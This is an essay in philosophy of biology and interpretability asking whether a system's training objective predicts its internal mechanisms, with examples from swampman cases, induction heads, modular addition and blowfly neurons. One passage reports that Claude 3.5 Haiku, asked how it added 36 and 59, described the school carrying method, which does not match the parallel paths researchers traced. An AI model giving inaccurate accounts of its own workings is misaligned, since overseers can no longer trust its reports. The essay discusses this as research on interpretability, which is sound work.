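Donald Davidson (1987) imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turning it into an exact physical replica of him. The replica's heart pumps as well as his did, so it has the same function on Cummins's definition. But it has no intended function, because nobody made it, and no selected function, because it has no ancestors. Many people find it absurd to deny that this heart is for pumping. Garson, following Millikan, treats the selected-function theory as a definition like "water is H₂O", which describes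 something in nature and need not match everybody's intuitions.

Suppose a storm in a scrapyard assembled an exact duplicate of a cash register, and someone received it, sealed, alongside a register from a factory. Whether or not the duplicate has a function, knowing what the factory makes gives the owner good reason to expect that the factory's register contains a part that stores the running total, even if the register has jammed and can't add. The owner has no such reason to expect that part in the storm's machine, because storms don't tend to produce parts suited to adding. The owner would first need to see the machine add correctly or learn that it was a duplicate.

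A system's function is therefore evidence about its mechanism only through the process that produced the system, and it is weak evidence if that process was bad at fitting parts to the task. An ordinary copy of a trained network differs from the storm's register because its weights depend, through the original's weights, on the original's training, so the inference from function to mechanism still applies. The random transformers of Zhong and Andreas are more like the storm's register, since nothing had shaped their internal layers for the tasks they could do.

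### Three candidates for a network's function

For a trained network, the designer's intention, the training objective and the effects that training reinforced can all differ. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes an imaginary bank whose network, SmartCredit, assigns credit scores. The designers want it to judge whether people are likely to repay a loan. They train it on millions of old cases, adjusting its weights until its scores are close to those human assessors gave. The objective therefore rewards agreement with the assessors, whether or not they were right.

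Suppose the assessors had marked down people from certain neighbourhoods without good reason. A part of the network that detected those neighbourhoods would bring the network's scores closer to the assessors' scores, so training would strengthen it. Detecting neighbourhoods would be the part's selected function, although the designers never wanted it and it appears nowhere in the objective. Someone who predicted SmartCredit's internals from what the designers wanted would miss this part. To predict it from the objective, they would also need to know something about the old cases. Cappelen and Dever note that the same initial network, given different data, could have learned to assess political affiliation instead.

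People disagree about whether the effects that training reinforces in language models involve anything beyond text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pretraining stabilises a tendency to produce probable continuations. Pretraining doesn't discourage a false continuation if it is the most probable one, but later training on people's ratings can discourage it for being false. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that pretraining can give a model a function that concerns the world, since a network could learn to predict an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing. Grindrod also finds it odd that a relatively marginal later stage of training should give a model such a function. This second argument is weaker now than in 2024, because improvements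 increasingly come from the later stages.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that representing the world may be a means of predicting the next word. Keeping track of some physics, for example, helps a model continue a physics textbook. Hearts spread because they helped animals survive and reproduce, and they did that by pumping. Likewise, training might reinforce a part for tracking a physical quantity even though the loss measures only word prediction. This doesn't settle what the model's words mean, which is Grindrod's main concern, but it does imply that we can't list the functions of a network's parts from the loss alone.

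### Does gradient descent count as selection?

Ordinary natural selection acts on a population of individuals that reproduce. Training usually adjusts a single network, whose weights don't reproduce, so the description so far of training as selecting parts has been convenient but imprecise.

Garson argues that a part can acquire a function without reproducing. Synapses, the connections between neurons, don't copy themselves, but some outlast others because of what they do. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and so keep using it. Garson counts both processes as sources of new functions. On his generalised theory, a part's function is the activity that caused it to reproduce more, or persist longer, than its rivals in a population. He thinks anyone who accepts the traditional theory should accept this one, because it is equally good at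 distinguishing functions from accidents, explaining why a part exists and accounting for malfunction, but doesn't require copying.

Critics replied that the theory implies that rocks have functions. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones last because they are hard, but hardness isn't *for* resisting erosion. Garson first answered that rocks on a beach don't affect one another and so aren't a population. The critics then imagined rocks in a tumbler, where they grind against each other. Garson's revised definition requires members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects by using common resources. The rocks in the tumbler don't share a resource that any of them needs to last, so they aren't a population under this definition.

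Weights arguably do share one, namely the remaining error. Take a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, that both start at zero. Its output is 3*a* + *b* and the correct output is 1, so let the loss be

*L* = ½(1 − 3*a* − *b*)²

Gradient descent changes *a* three times as fast as *b*, and both changes are proportional to the remaining error, 1 − 3*a* − *b*. With small steps, training ends at *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, where the error is zero. If *a* had stayed at zero, *b* would have grown to 1. So the growth of *a* reduced the error that would otherwise have made *b* grow further. The comparison with a population is still loose, since *b* ends at a smaller value instead of disappearing, and the two weights aren't rival versions of the same part.

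*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) looks for variation in the random starting weights. A large network begins with many patterns of weights, and gradient descent amplifies the ones that reduce the error and weakens the others. This fits Zhong and Andreas's suggestion that a wide random network already contains many different computations.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, drops the requirement of a population. He requires only that a system's features vary randomly, that some states last longer than others, and that a new state lasts about as long as the one it came from. His example is a single combination lock, which never reproduces, with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. At one random guess per second, finding a target phrase would take about 10²⁵ years. If correct letters stay fixed while the others keep spinning, it takes about ten minutes, even if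 the wheels must reach their correct letters in order.

Arthur includes neural networks among his examples. Gradient descent seems to meet two of his conditions, since its steps are small and shrink as the network approaches a good solution, so good settings tend to last. Random variation is harder to find. The starting weights are random, and the order of the training examples usually is too, but the computer calculates each step to reduce the loss.

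Goldstein and Levinstein call this the crucial difference from natural selection, but argue that it doesn't matter to a theory of function, because in both cases an optimisation process creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. The difference does matter at the start of training. Natural selection can favour only effects that some organism has had, while the gradient measures what would happen if a weight changed slightly. In the two-weight example, both weights start at zero and contribute nothing, yet the first step enlarges them for an effect that neither has had. After that step they contribute, and later steps depend on what they contribute.

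Those who still insist that functions require reproduction can use Millikan's idea of a derived function, as does Brandon Conley, one of the critics Garson answers. A synapse can get its function from the mechanism that produced it, because that mechanism evolved to produce useful synapses. Similarly, a weight might get its function from a training algorithm that engineers built to produce useful weights.

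Which of these accounts is right matters little for predicting mechanisms. The update rule changes each weight according to how that weight affects the loss, so a part's effect on the loss can explain why training strengthened it. The storm's cash register lacks this causal connection. Some parts of a trained network may lack it too, because random initial structure can survive training almost unchanged.

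### Induction heads and the evidence of training history

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, complain that most research on network internals describes what a finished model computes but not why it developed that way. Induction heads are one case where researchers have studied both.

An attention head is one of the units that carry out attention in a transformer, and an induction head is one that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose the name "Okonkwo" consists of the tokens "Okon" and "kwo" and has already appeared once. When "Okon" appears again, the induction head attends to the "kwo" that followed the earlier "Okon" and raises the probability that "kwo" comes next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token before it. Without that mark, the induction head couldn't identify this "kwo" as a token that had followed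 "Okon".

Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, in transformers with at least two attention layers. At the same time, the models become much better at using earlier text, which the researchers measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. Models with one layer, which normally can't form induction heads, showed no such jump. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form them, the jump appeared. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the ability to use earlier text.

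The ablations support the claim that the heads now play a causal role in this ability. The timing suggests that training strengthened them because of this contribution, but two things can develop together without one explaining the other. Separating the reasons why training changed the weights would provide better evidence.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, do this by choosing an internal state at one position in a text and dividing the gradient into three parts. Direct learning comes from the state's effect on the prediction of the next token. Pre-caching comes from its effect on later predictions, since later positions can draw on it through attention. Circuit sharing is the rest of the gradient, which doesn't pass through the state. It can still shape the state because a transformer uses the same weights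 at every position, so a weight change that helps elsewhere also affects the state.

One experiment used a task that needs a circuit much like an induction head. The first half of each sequence is random. The second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed the token "A" in the first half. A two-layer transformer can solve this if its first layer marks each position that comes after an "A" and its second layer collects the tokens at those positions. The first layer makes these marks during the random half, but they help predict the next token only in the second half.

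Rofin and colleagues then trained similar models with the pre-caching signal blocked. Later positions could still read earlier ones, so the models could have run the same circuit, but training could no longer adjust an earlier state to improve later predictions. These models failed to learn the task. This is good evidence that the marks in the successful models are there because later positions use them. Ablating the finished network would have shown only that the marks are useful now.

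The same method helps with a network trained on Othello, a board game in which two players place tiles on 64 squares. The network saw only lists of moves and learned to predict legal ones. Probes can still read much of the board from its activations, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. Rofin and colleagues repeated the network's training run and estimated how far each part of the gradient had pushed it towards its final representation of the squares. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and positive numbers mean a push towards that representation.

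| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Direct learning had no detectable influence on how the network represents squares that don't affect the next move. The network represents these squares partly because they help with later moves, but more because the same weights are useful at other positions. Someone who assumed that every part's function was to predict the next move would have expected the network to ignore these squares. It does represent them less accurately than the others, as expected without a direct signal.

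This method requires a complete second training run, which is too expensive for a large language model. For Google's Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues could only disturb features of the finished network and compare the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. They say this estimates the balance of influences only near the end of training. This limitation matters if a part's function can change, since training might first strengthen a head because it copies names and later preserve it for another reason.

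## The argument from function to mechanism

Training records can explain why a part is in a network, but only after somebody has found the part. Cosmides and Tooby wanted to work in the other direction. They study how natural selection shaped the human mind, and they argued that researchers who know what a brain evolved to do can predict parts of it that nobody has found yet. Their reasoning applies to anything that some process has shaped for a task, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

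1. Natural selection, training or an engineer shaped the system to do a task, F.
2. That process was effective enough to fit the system's structure to F.
3. Few mechanisms can do F with the materials and information available.
4. So the system probably contains one of those few mechanisms.

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, accept that a task doesn't determine a unique mechanism, but claim that it leaves few enough candidates to test experimentally. But a researcher who is 90% sure of each of the three premises may be only 70% sure that all of them are true.

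### Hamilton's rule as a task analysis

Cosmides and Tooby's most detailed example is helping relatives. An animal that gives up some of its own reproduction to help a relative can still spread its genes, because the relative may carry the same ones. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when this pays. Other things being equal, selection favours helping when

*C* < *rB*

Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *B* is the number the relative gains. Relatedness, *r*, is the probability that a randomly chosen gene in the helper is also in the relative because both inherited it from a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose the helper loses one offspring by sharing food and the relative gains three. Selection favours sharing with a full sibling, because *rB* is 1.5 and exceeds *C*, but not with a first cousin, because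 *rB* is only 0.375.

The rule doesn't describe brains, but an animal needs certain information to follow it. Cosmides and Tooby therefore divide the task into subtasks. The animal has to tell relatives from strangers and close relatives from distant ones, estimate the cost and the benefit, and combine this information into a decision.

Each subtask suggests mechanisms to test. An animal might treat as siblings those nursed by the same female as itself, those it lived with when young, or those that look or smell like its mother. Living together is a good cue in a species where only siblings share a home, but it can't distinguish siblings from cousins if cousins live there too. In humans, "looks like me" is a poor candidate because our ancestors had no mirrors. If an experiment seemed to show that people use this cue, Cosmides and Tooby would check whether people were really using "looks like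 my mother". Vampire bats help each other only by regurgitating blood, so they could estimate the cost and benefit of helping directly from the volume of blood.

The analysis also counts against some candidate mechanisms. Many psychologists believed that human reasoning relies on general-purpose learning that starts with no knowledge of any particular subject. Cosmides and Tooby imagine a hunter-gatherer who has only this kind of learning. When she helps her sister, she cannot tell from anything she observes whether she helped too much or too little by Hamilton's standard.

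She can't safely learn the rule from her mother either. A mother is equally related to both daughters, so selection favours mothers who encourage one daughter to help the other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, but it favours daughters who help only when the benefit is more than twice the cost. If the cost is 1 and the benefit is 1.5, helping spreads the mother's genes but not the helpful daughter's.

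Natural selection can produce the rule even if nobody can observe whether it works. Individuals who help in the right proportions have more surviving relatives with the same genes, and these differences accumulate over many generations. This answers an objection that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* raises.

The encyclopedia also reports a better objection, that a few general mechanisms might do as well as many specialised ones if they were supplied with innate information about particular subjects. Hamilton's rule implies that some information about kinship has to get into the system, but not that a separate part handles it, or even that every subtask has its own step. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has hatched in its nest. A bird that follows the rule "feed whatever is in the nest" never has to estimate relatedness, and its behaviour agrees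 with Hamilton's rule well enough as long as cuckoos are rare.

Hamilton's rule is also an unusually favourable example, because it applies to every species. Most predictions about the human mind depend on details of our ancestors' lives. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we can be confident that our ancestors had two sexes and collected plants, but not about details like the size and structure of their groups, and specific predictions usually depend on such details.

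### Would an unguided search find the same mechanisms?

Cosmides and Tooby claim that researchers who search without a theory of function will probably miss mechanisms like these. Hamilton's rule isn't intuitive, so nobody would have looked for a mechanism that followed it. After Hamilton published it, biologists began to find such mechanisms in many animals. Cosmides and Tooby applied the same strategy to trade and favours, and predicted that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats.

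This history is good evidence that a theory of function helps, but weaker evidence that researchers need one, since we don't know what they would have found without it. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment, in which lesioning revealed no sign of an adder, supports Cosmides and Tooby. But researchers have also found mechanisms they didn't predict, including the method of modular addition described below. Such mechanisms are easier to find in a small neural network than in a brain.

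### Spandrels and by-products

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) attacked the premise that selection fits structure to function. The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels contains a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water from a pitcher. The spandrels are by-products of putting a dome on four arches, and the artists made good use of them. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spandrels to hold them.

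Critics replied that these triangles are not true spandrels and are adaptations after all. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, answered that their number and roughly triangular shape are unavoidable whatever one calls them.

Gould and Lewontin think biologists often mistake a by-product for something that selection shaped. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help itself stand up, as a museum display suggested, but that wouldn't explain why they were tiny. Its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk because their growth was linked to that of the head and hind legs, which were getting bigger. Biologists can also be wrong about what counts as a part. The human chin looks like a single part, but it results from the interaction of two growing regions of the jaw.

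These examples are mainly a problem for guessing a part's function from the part, and less so for predicting the parts from a function. An engineer who knew the materials and knew that the builders wanted a dome on four round arches could predict the four triangles without seeing the church, even though nobody wanted the triangles. *Tyrannosaurus* is a harder case, because someone who worked out what a large predator needs would have no reason to expect front legs too short to reach its mouth. Predicting them would require knowing about its ancestors and how its body grew.

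Cosmides and Tooby reply that they never claimed every trait has a function. They divide traits into adaptations, by-products of adaptations, and random noise, and claim only that selection produced all complex functional organisation. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) likewise calls natural selection the only known process that can produce complex functional mechanisms in organisms.

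I find this reply convincing for an eye, whose lens, iris and retina work together too well to have been arranged by accident. It gives little support to claims about a simple feature like a chin. The argument from function is therefore better for predicting sets of parts that must work together than for explaining single features.

The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. *Adaptationism, exaptationism, and evolutionary behavioral science* argues that researchers must test and reject explanations based on adaptation before they conclude that a trait is a by-product. Gould and Lewontin object that when one such explanation fails, biologists invent another.

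Their example is an experiment by David Barash on mountain bluebirds. While the male was away, Barash put a stuffed male near the nest, and counted how often the returning male attacked the model and his mate. He did this at two nests, three times each, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The attacks declined, and Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity when another male could still father the offspring. But the males might have learned that the model was fake. Barash could have tested this by showing the model to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't. When another team tried a similar experiment on eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates after examining the model. The team suggested that mates might be harder to replace in that species, which would make both results fit the theory.

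If researchers can always change the supposed task to fit the result, they can never rule out every adaptive explanation. If they must do so before considering the by-product explanation, they will never consider it. A fair test requires them to specify the task in advance and to say which result would count against it.

### Neurons left over from early training

It is easier to test whether a part is a by-product or a leftover in a neural network, because researchers can train the network again and change one thing. They have done this with class-selective neurons, which are units in an image classifier that respond much more to one category than to others. A unit's selectivity is

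(*m* − *o*) / (*m* + *o*)

where *m* is its average activity for its favourite category and *o* is its average activity for the rest. A unit that averages 3 for ostriches and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds only to ostriches has a selectivity of 1.

Units that respond mainly to one category, such as ostriches, are common even in the early and middle layers of image classifiers, but their presence does not show that the network uses them to recognise ostriches. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need such units by adding a penalty for selectivity to the loss. They exempted the final layer, which has to distinguish the categories to do the task. In ResNet18, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. In ResNet20, reducing it by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor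 of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. They also checked that the networks had not just moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

If networks can do without this selectivity, why do they develop it? In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) measured it in a larger network, ResNet-50, throughout 90 epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the training photographs). Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it fell quickly over the next few epochs but did not disappear.

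They then strongly penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times in training. Networks penalized from the beginning learned much less well than normal ones, but those penalized from the end of the first epoch, or of any of the next few, did almost as well. Consistent with this, disabling the most selective units did more damage early in training than later, though the trend was less clear in one of the middle sections. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are remnants of a stage when they were useful.

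How the selective units helped is less certain. At the start of training, the early and late layers represent images in similar ways, so Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the late layers use crude category signals from the early ones. A simpler possibility is that a strong penalty on selectivity in the first epoch disrupts learning for some other reason. Strongly encouraging selectivity at the start also made the networks worse. At every stage, disabling random units in these layers did more damage than disabling the most selective ones. The experiments covered only one family of networks and one collection of photographs.

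Biderman and colleagues cite this work in their case for studying training. It also limits the premise that training fits structure to the task. Gradient descent improves the network from its current state, and it may leave a part that is no longer useful in place if the part does little harm. In the last section of ResNet-50, selective units stayed common, and disabling them did more damage than disabling random ones. The task requires category information there, so a prediction based on the task would have been right. Someone who extended that prediction to the early layers would also have found selective units, but would have misunderstood why they were there.

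### How many mechanisms can do a task?

Even if training fits a network closely to its task, we can infer little about the network's mechanism unless few mechanisms can do that task. Cosmides and Tooby compare a Walkman, a portable cassette player, with a paperweight. Someone who had never seen a Walkman but knew that it had to play taped music during exercise could infer that it needs a place for the tape, a device that turns magnetic patterns into sound, and a case only slightly bigger than a tape. Someone who knew only that an object was a paperweight could infer only that it is fairly heavy. How precisely one describes the task also matters, because "entertainment device" is much less informative than "portable tape player".

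Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins (2021) make a similar claim about brains and neural networks, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer mechanisms can do it, so two systems that do a hard task are more likely to resemble each other than two that do an easy one. On this view, it is not very surprising that networks trained to recognise objects in realistic photographs develop activity resembling that in the visual areas of primate brains.

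Part of this is simple logic. If we add a requirement to a task, every mechanism that does the new task also does the old one, so the number of suitable mechanisms can't rise. But a thousand out of a million might remain, and they might not resemble each other. A hard task can also leave many mechanisms possible. Memorising a million random phone numbers is hard, but there are countless ways to arrange them in memory. The principle is a reason to expect resemblance, but researchers still have to check how much there is.

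### Modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 11 plus 4 is 3. It is a good test because it is simple enough for researchers to work out what a network is doing. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do it on a clock with 113 positions, using 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible questions. At first the network memorised those answers and did badly on the rest. Much later, it began to answer the unseen questions correctly, which a table of memorised answers could not have done.

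Nanda and colleagues examined the network and found that it used trigonometry. Numbers can be assigned angles, as on a 12-hour clock, where each hour adds 30°, so 4 is at 120° and 11 is at 330°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| 11 | 330° | 0.87 | −0.50 |

It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, where *A* and *B* are the two angles:

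cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = −0.43 + 0.43 = 0

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock. Finally, the network scores each possible answer by taking the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The correct answer, 3, scores 1. The neighbouring answers, 2 and 4, score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

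On a clock with 113 positions, the neighbouring answers would score about 0.998, barely less than the correct answer's 1. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from several clocks that run at different speeds. On a 12-hour clock running at five times the normal speed, each hour is 150° instead of 30°. The neighbours 2 and 4 now score −0.87, although 8 and 10 score 0.87. When we add the scores from the normal and fast clocks, the correct answer, 3, totals 2 and no other answer totals more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five speeds.

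Later that year, Ziqian Zhong, whose research with Andreas on random transformers came afterwards, and three colleagues found that some networks do the same task differently. They called the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network also places numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of multiplying their cosines and sines. For 4 and 11, the average is

((−0.50 + 0.87) / 2, (0.87 − 0.50) / 2) = (0.18, 0.18)

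Other pairs that add up to 3 have averages on the same line through the centre of the circle. The average is (0.68, 0.68) for 1 and 2, and (−0.18, −0.18) for 5 and 10. The network therefore only has to find which line the average is on, like finding which cut through a pizza passes through an olive.

It can do this without multiplying anything, by using absolute values, which ignore minus signs. If the average is (*x*, *y*), one can calculate

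|*x*| − |*y*| and (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|) / √2

These are roughly the cosine and sine of the sum, apart from an overall scale. For 4 and 11 they are 0 and 0.26, which again points to 3 o'clock. 5 and 10 give the same values, because the minus signs cancel.

The Pizza has a weakness when two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, such as 4 and 10, because their average is at the centre and contains no information about their sum. On a clock with a prime number of positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite at one speed is usually not nearly opposite at another. The weakness also helps researchers tell the two methods apart, because the distance between the two numbers affects a Pizza network's scores but not a Clock network's. Zhong and colleagues found Clocks in networks with ordinary attention and Pizzas in networks whose attention gave both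 numbers a fixed, equal weight. Small changes to the design or the starting weights could switch a network from one method to the other.

Gavin McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. If they are right, the difference between the two is weaker evidence than it seems against the premise that few mechanisms can do a given task. They call the algorithm the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, after an old result about identifying a number from its remainders. On the 12-hour clock, for example, if the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, it must be 3, 7 or 11. If it is also divisible by 3, it must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. Only 3 is on both lists. With a prime number of positions there are no exact lists like these, but each speed still favours a scattered set of answers, and only the correct answer does well at every speed.

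Any two successful mechanisms look alike if described vaguely enough, since both "produce the right answer". But McCracken and colleagues' description is specific enough to exclude a memorised table. It also implies that the number of speeds a network needs grows only logarithmically with the number of positions, which they confirmed in experiments on several kinds of network. I think both papers are right at the level of detail they describe. The task and the kind of network made it likely that the network would combine several circles, and details of the architecture determined whether it multiplied or averaged the points on them.

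### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Large language models also learn addition, but only as a small part of learning to predict text. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36 + 59" and found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the total, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. If the first path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only possibility.

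When someone asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggested that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Explaining arithmetic and doing it are separate tasks, so a model can succeed at both without any part that reports how it calculates. Anthropic traced the paths through a simplified copy that imitates the model imperfectly, so its account of the calculation may be incomplete, but it is better evidence than the model's own description.

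Someone predicting this mechanism from the task would probably have chosen the school method, because it is the one most people know. They would have been wrong because they had overlooked an alternative. The premise that few mechanisms can do a task is about all possible mechanisms, and researchers can easily confuse it with having thought of only a few.

They would have done better to ask what every correct method must have in common.

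| Prediction about adding two-digit numbers | Does the task require it? | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| The last digit of the answer depends on both last digits | Yes | One path calculates it |
| The tens digit also depends on the last digits | Yes: 36 + 53 is 89, but 36 + 59 is 95 | It does, once the two paths combine |
| A separate step carries the 1 | No | No such step |
| The system finishes the last digit before it starts on the tens | No | The paths run in parallel |

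The second row suggests that the approximate path uses more than the tens digits. With only the 3 and the 5, the total could be anything from 80 to 98, so both 85 and 95 would fit. To choose between them, something in the model has to detect that 6 and 9 add up to more than ten. The school method does this by carrying, and the approximate path can do it by treating 59 as nearly 60.

### When the inference is strong

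The argument from function is strongest when it predicts what information a system must have and what its output must depend on. If every mechanism that does the task needs a certain piece of information, the prediction holds even for mechanisms nobody has thought of. The earlier argument that a device reading brackets from left to right needs at least 31 internal states was of this kind. Predictions about the general form of a mechanism, such as circles for modular addition, also depend on the type of network and how it was trained. Predictions about the exact procedure are weakest, since small changes in design can alter it.

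The inference from function to mechanism is much stronger when we know that the system actually does the task. Cosmides and Tooby note that a species may not help its relatives, but if it has evolved the ability to help them, the mechanism must conform to Hamilton's rule. Similarly, once a network has correctly answered thousands of unseen addition questions, we no longer need to assume that its training was effective. The network must contain, or be able to construct from its input, some mechanism that works. Knowing the function still helps us choose which of the system's many capabilities to analyse, and helps us understand systems that we can't observe working, such as the jammed cash register.

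How the training went matters too. A network can reduce its loss by memorising its training examples, without acquiring the mechanism that the task seems to call for, as Nanda and colleagues' network did at first. Testing the network on new examples reveals the memorisation. An incomplete description of the task, like the four payment rules that didn't single out addition, is harder to guard against.

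The argument also never shows that a system contains only the parts its function requires. A researcher could correctly predict every part ResNet-50 needs to sort photographs and still be surprised by the ostrich units in its middle layers.

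## Deriving a prediction about internal structure from the task

Cosmides and Tooby worked out by hand what Hamilton's rule requires of an animal. The psychologist John Anderson, in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, sets out a general procedure for derivations of this kind, which he calls rational analysis:

1. Specify the system's goals precisely.
2. Build a formal model of the environment that the system is adapted to.
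3. Make as few assumptions as possible about the costs of computation.
4. Derive the best behaviour, given steps 1 to 3.
5. Compare it with experimental findings.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the assumptions and repeat.

Anderson applies the procedure to human memory, which he compares to a library. The goal is to retrieve the memories that the present situation calls for. Retrieving a useless one has a small cost, *C*ₚ, and failing to retrieve a needed one has a larger cost, *C*ᵣ. The best policy is to consider memories in order of the probability, *p*, that they are needed, and to stop when

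*p* · *C*ᵣ < (1 − *p*) · *C*ₚ

If missing a needed memory is 20 times as bad as retrieving a useless one, the search should stop once *p*, the probability that the next memory is needed, falls below 1/21, or about 5%. Researchers can't record every time a person needs a memory, so Anderson estimated *p* with a model that another researcher had fitted to library loans. In that model, books differ in popularity and become less popular with age. If memories that are more likely to be needed come to mind faster, the model reproduces the known curves of how people speed up with practice and how they forget.

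Other psychologists had explained the practice curve by chunking, a mechanism by which the mind bundles several steps into one. Anderson accepts that chunking may happen, but argues that the curve is not evidence for it, because it follows from how people use information in the world. Rational analysis in this form predicts behaviour without specifying the mechanism, as in Dennett's example of the alarm clock. To predict something about the mechanism, researchers need a task whose best solution requires a part they can measure to have a particular property.

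### A response curve in the fly's eye

Laughlin (1981), in *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity*, made a prediction of this kind about the large monopolar cells of the blowfly. Each cell receives signals from six light-sensitive cells that receive light from the same point, and its voltage changes when that point becomes brighter or darker than the background. The voltage is noisy and has a limited range, so the cell has only a limited number of distinguishable responses. If the curve relating voltage to contrast is too steep, the cell reaches its limits at moderate contrasts and can't distinguish stronger ones. If the curve is too shallow, much of the cell's range is used for contrasts that rarely occur.

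Suppose the goal is to transmit as much information as possible, and the noise is the same at every voltage. Information, in bits, is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is how often the cell gives response *i*. This is greatest when the cell gives every response equally often. The cell can achieve that by matching its response, as a fraction of its range, to the proportion of contrasts in its surroundings that are lower than the present one. In other words, its response curve should follow the cumulative distribution of natural contrasts.

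For example, suppose a cell has 20 distinguishable responses, and contrasts fall into five bands of equal width and are spread evenly within each band.

| Brightness of the point | How often it occurs | Responses available on a straight line | Responses available on the cumulative curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much darker than average | 5% | 4 | 1 |
| Darker | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| About average | 50% | 4 | 10 |
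| Brighter | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Much brighter | 5% | 4 | 1 |

On the straight line, the cell uses its middle four responses half the time and its top four only 5% of the time. It transmits about 3.86 bits, as much as a cell with 14 or 15 equally used responses would transmit. On the cumulative curve, it uses each response 5% of the time and transmits log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits, which is the maximum for 20 responses.

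Laughlin measured contrasts in natural surroundings, including woodland, and used them to calculate the response curve a cell should have. He then recorded the voltages of real cells while suddenly changing the brightness of a light. The responses lay close to the predicted curve.

The S shape of the curve is weak evidence by itself, since many neurons respond little to weak stimuli and level off at strong ones. The cumulative curve of almost anything whose middle values are the most common is also S-shaped. The match in steepness is stronger evidence, because Laughlin derived the prediction from the scenery and didn't adjust it to fit the recordings. But even a perfect match wouldn't show how the synapses produce the curve. And if the noise varied with the voltage, a different curve would be best.

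### Keeping track of a hidden state

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) makes a prediction about the activations of a whole network, whereas Laughlin's was about one type of cell. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on text from hidden Markov processes. Such a process is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and either stays in that state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend on its current state. An observer sees only the tokens. To predict them as well as possible, the observer must track how probable each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. They call this list of probabilities a belief state.

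The observer updates the belief after each token by the rule

*b*′ = *b* *T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*b* *T*⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

*b* is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and *x* is the token that has just appeared. Each entry of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in one state will emit *x* and move to another. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add to 1.

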